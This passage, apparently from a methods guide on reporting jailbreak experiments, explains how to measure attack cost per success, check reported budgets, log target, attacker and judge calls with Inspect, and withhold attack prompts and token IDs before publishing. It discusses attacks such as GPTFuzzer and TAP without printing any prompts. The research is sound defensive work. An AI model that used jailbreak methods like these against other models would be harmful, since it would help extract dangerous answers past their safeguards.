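The average over successes understates the filter's effect, since Sampler's figure rises by only half. With failures included, Sampler needs 4.6 times as many target calls per success. The filter also removes Sampler's advantage in rental cost.

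The number of calls per success depends on the budget. If the researchers had stopped Sampler after five calls per request, it would have made 846 calls for 66 successes, or 12.8 calls per success. The last ten calls allowed per request under the full budget add 22 successes, at 39.5 calls each. The number of calls per success is therefore as hard to interpret without the budget as ASR is.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for comparing language models by cost, calculates the expected cost of a success separately for each problem. It divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds, because a method with success probability p needs 1/p independent attempts on average. This gives hard problems more weight than dividing total cost by total successes does. For example, if one problem has a 50% chance of success per attempt and another has 1%, they need an average of 2 and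 100 attempts, and the mean of those is 51. If both problems get the same number of attempts, dividing total attempts by total successes gives about four. Researchers should say which calculation they used.

If an attack never succeeds, *Cost-of-Pass* sets the cost to infinity. For an experiment with a limited budget, reporting the compute used, as in "no successes in 4,000 target calls", is more informative.

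The definition of success can also change a ranking. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and included failed attempts in the costs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. When a task counted only if all 20 trials succeeded, GPT-6 Astra rose to second and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third. An attacker may need only one harmful answer from a jailbreak, but someone who wants to reuse a prompt needs it to work reliably.

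### Checks for reviewers

A reviewer can find many errors without rerunning anything:

- Add up the parts. A small gap, like the one in Thomassen's GPU-hours, may be rounding, but a large one usually means that an activity is missing.
- Calculate utilisation from the FLOPs and the GPU-hours. Sampler's run without the filter comes to 3.4%. If the record gave 0.02 GPU-hours instead of 1.0, the result would be 171%, which is impossible. Likely causes are a wrong unit, the hours of one GPU reported for several, or cached tokens included in the FLOPs.
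- Look for a GPU type beside the GPU-hours, which mean little without one.
- Compare the budgets of the baseline and the new method. If the baseline ran at the default from its original paper while the new method got more tries, the researchers should rerun the baseline.
- Look for the judge. An attack that stops at the first success needs a verdict on every response, so a record with 2,320 target calls and no judge calls has probably left the judge out.
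- Ask for the curve if the paper gives results at only one budget. The ASR should never fall as the budget grows, and the area above the curve should match the average number of target calls.

The average number of target calls also has a minimum. Each failed request uses the whole budget B, and each success uses at least one call, so

average target calls ≥ (1 − ASR) · B + ASR

In one run by He and colleagues with Mistral as the attacker model, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 3% of requests against the larger gpt-oss model. If every failed request used the full budget of 100 target calls, the average would be at least 97, but the paper gives 61.4. Four other results with Mistral are also below their minimums, three for GPTFuzzer and one for TAP. Only one result with Qwen is below its minimum, by about half a call. The attacks may have stopped before using the full budget on some requests. If so,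 their ASRs at 100 calls may also be too low.

An omission is less serious if the researchers state it. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks for AI agents, notes that its reported costs exclude judge calls, infrastructure and discarded attempts. One agent, Sonnet 5.5, solved 38 of 75 tasks for $136.15, or $3.58 per success. Because of the note, readers know the full experiment cost more.

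### Evaluation software that keeps the log

Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), automatically records token use for every model, so researchers don't have to build the logging themselves. It can also limit what each sample uses, and in an attack experiment a sample would normally be one request. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes limits on time, messages, model responses, tokens and money. A sample that reaches its limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect", so it stays in the results as a failure.

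The table shows how far Inspect's logs fill the proposed record, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* and UK AISI's *Log Dataframes*, which explains how to export the data:

| Field | What Inspect provides |
| --- | --- |
| Models, versions and dates | Model names and settings, date, package versions and the exact version of the code |
| Budget and stopping rule | The limits, including any changes made during the run |
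| Calls | One count of model responses per sample, plus a detailed event log |
| Tokens | Token use for each sample |
| Time | Total time and working time for each sample |
| Failures | Errors, retries and any limit the sample reached |
| Money | Calculated from tokens if researchers supply the prices |
| GPU type, GPU-hours and energy | No dedicated fields |
| Tuning allowance | No dedicated field |

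Researchers can add the missing items to the log's general metadata. They also need to count target, attacker and judge calls from the event log, since the single count per sample doesn't separate them. The count per sample also includes cached answers, which take no new computation.

Inspect writes a log even when a run fails or is interrupted, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Retrying the run creates a second log, which reuses the samples the first run finished. Adding the two logs together would count those samples twice, but keeping only the second could leave out tokens used on samples the first run didn't finish. By default, Inspect saves the full request and response only for errors and the first few calls to each model, so anyone who wants to audit every call has to turn on full logging before the run.

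Automatic logs can also be wrong. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a correction on 19 October 2026 for Inspect undercounting tokens when one call sent several billed requests. Another correction that month made Inspect price each request at the rates of the model that answered it, which may differ from the model the researchers requested. A record should therefore include the software version.

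Other tools record some of the same fields. According to its *Usage Tracking* page, MASEval records input, output, cached and reasoning tokens for every model call, but it needs price information to calculate cost. *AdversariaLLM* also logs FLOPs for attacks on open-weight models.

### Details to withhold

A full log of a successful attack contains everything needed to repeat it. Before publishing, researchers should remove the attack prompts, the harmful answers, the attacker model's drafts and instructions, and any templates or suffixes. They should also remove token IDs, which *AdversariaLLM* saves by default, because anyone with the model's tokenizer can turn them back into text. They may also need to withhold a specially trained attacker model and any random seed that public code could use to recreate a working prompt.

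Researchers can leave all of this out of the compute record. They can replace each request with a number and publish the method, model roles, token counts, times, outcomes and which call first succeeded. Readers can then recalculate every curve and the compute used per success, though they can't check the judge's verdicts.

Inspect can read a log's header without its samples, and the header is a useful starting point for a public version of the log. It may still be unsafe to publish because it includes the settings passed to the attack code, and those settings could contain a template. Sample summaries are riskier because they include the input text.

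Researchers can give the full log to the model's developer and to a reviewer who agrees to keep it private. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that would change if anyone altered the log. The reviewer can then confirm that the private log is the one the researchers had when they published the record. If an attack still works on a widely used model, researchers may be wise to delay publishing the success rates for each type of harm, since these would show attackers where the model is weakest.
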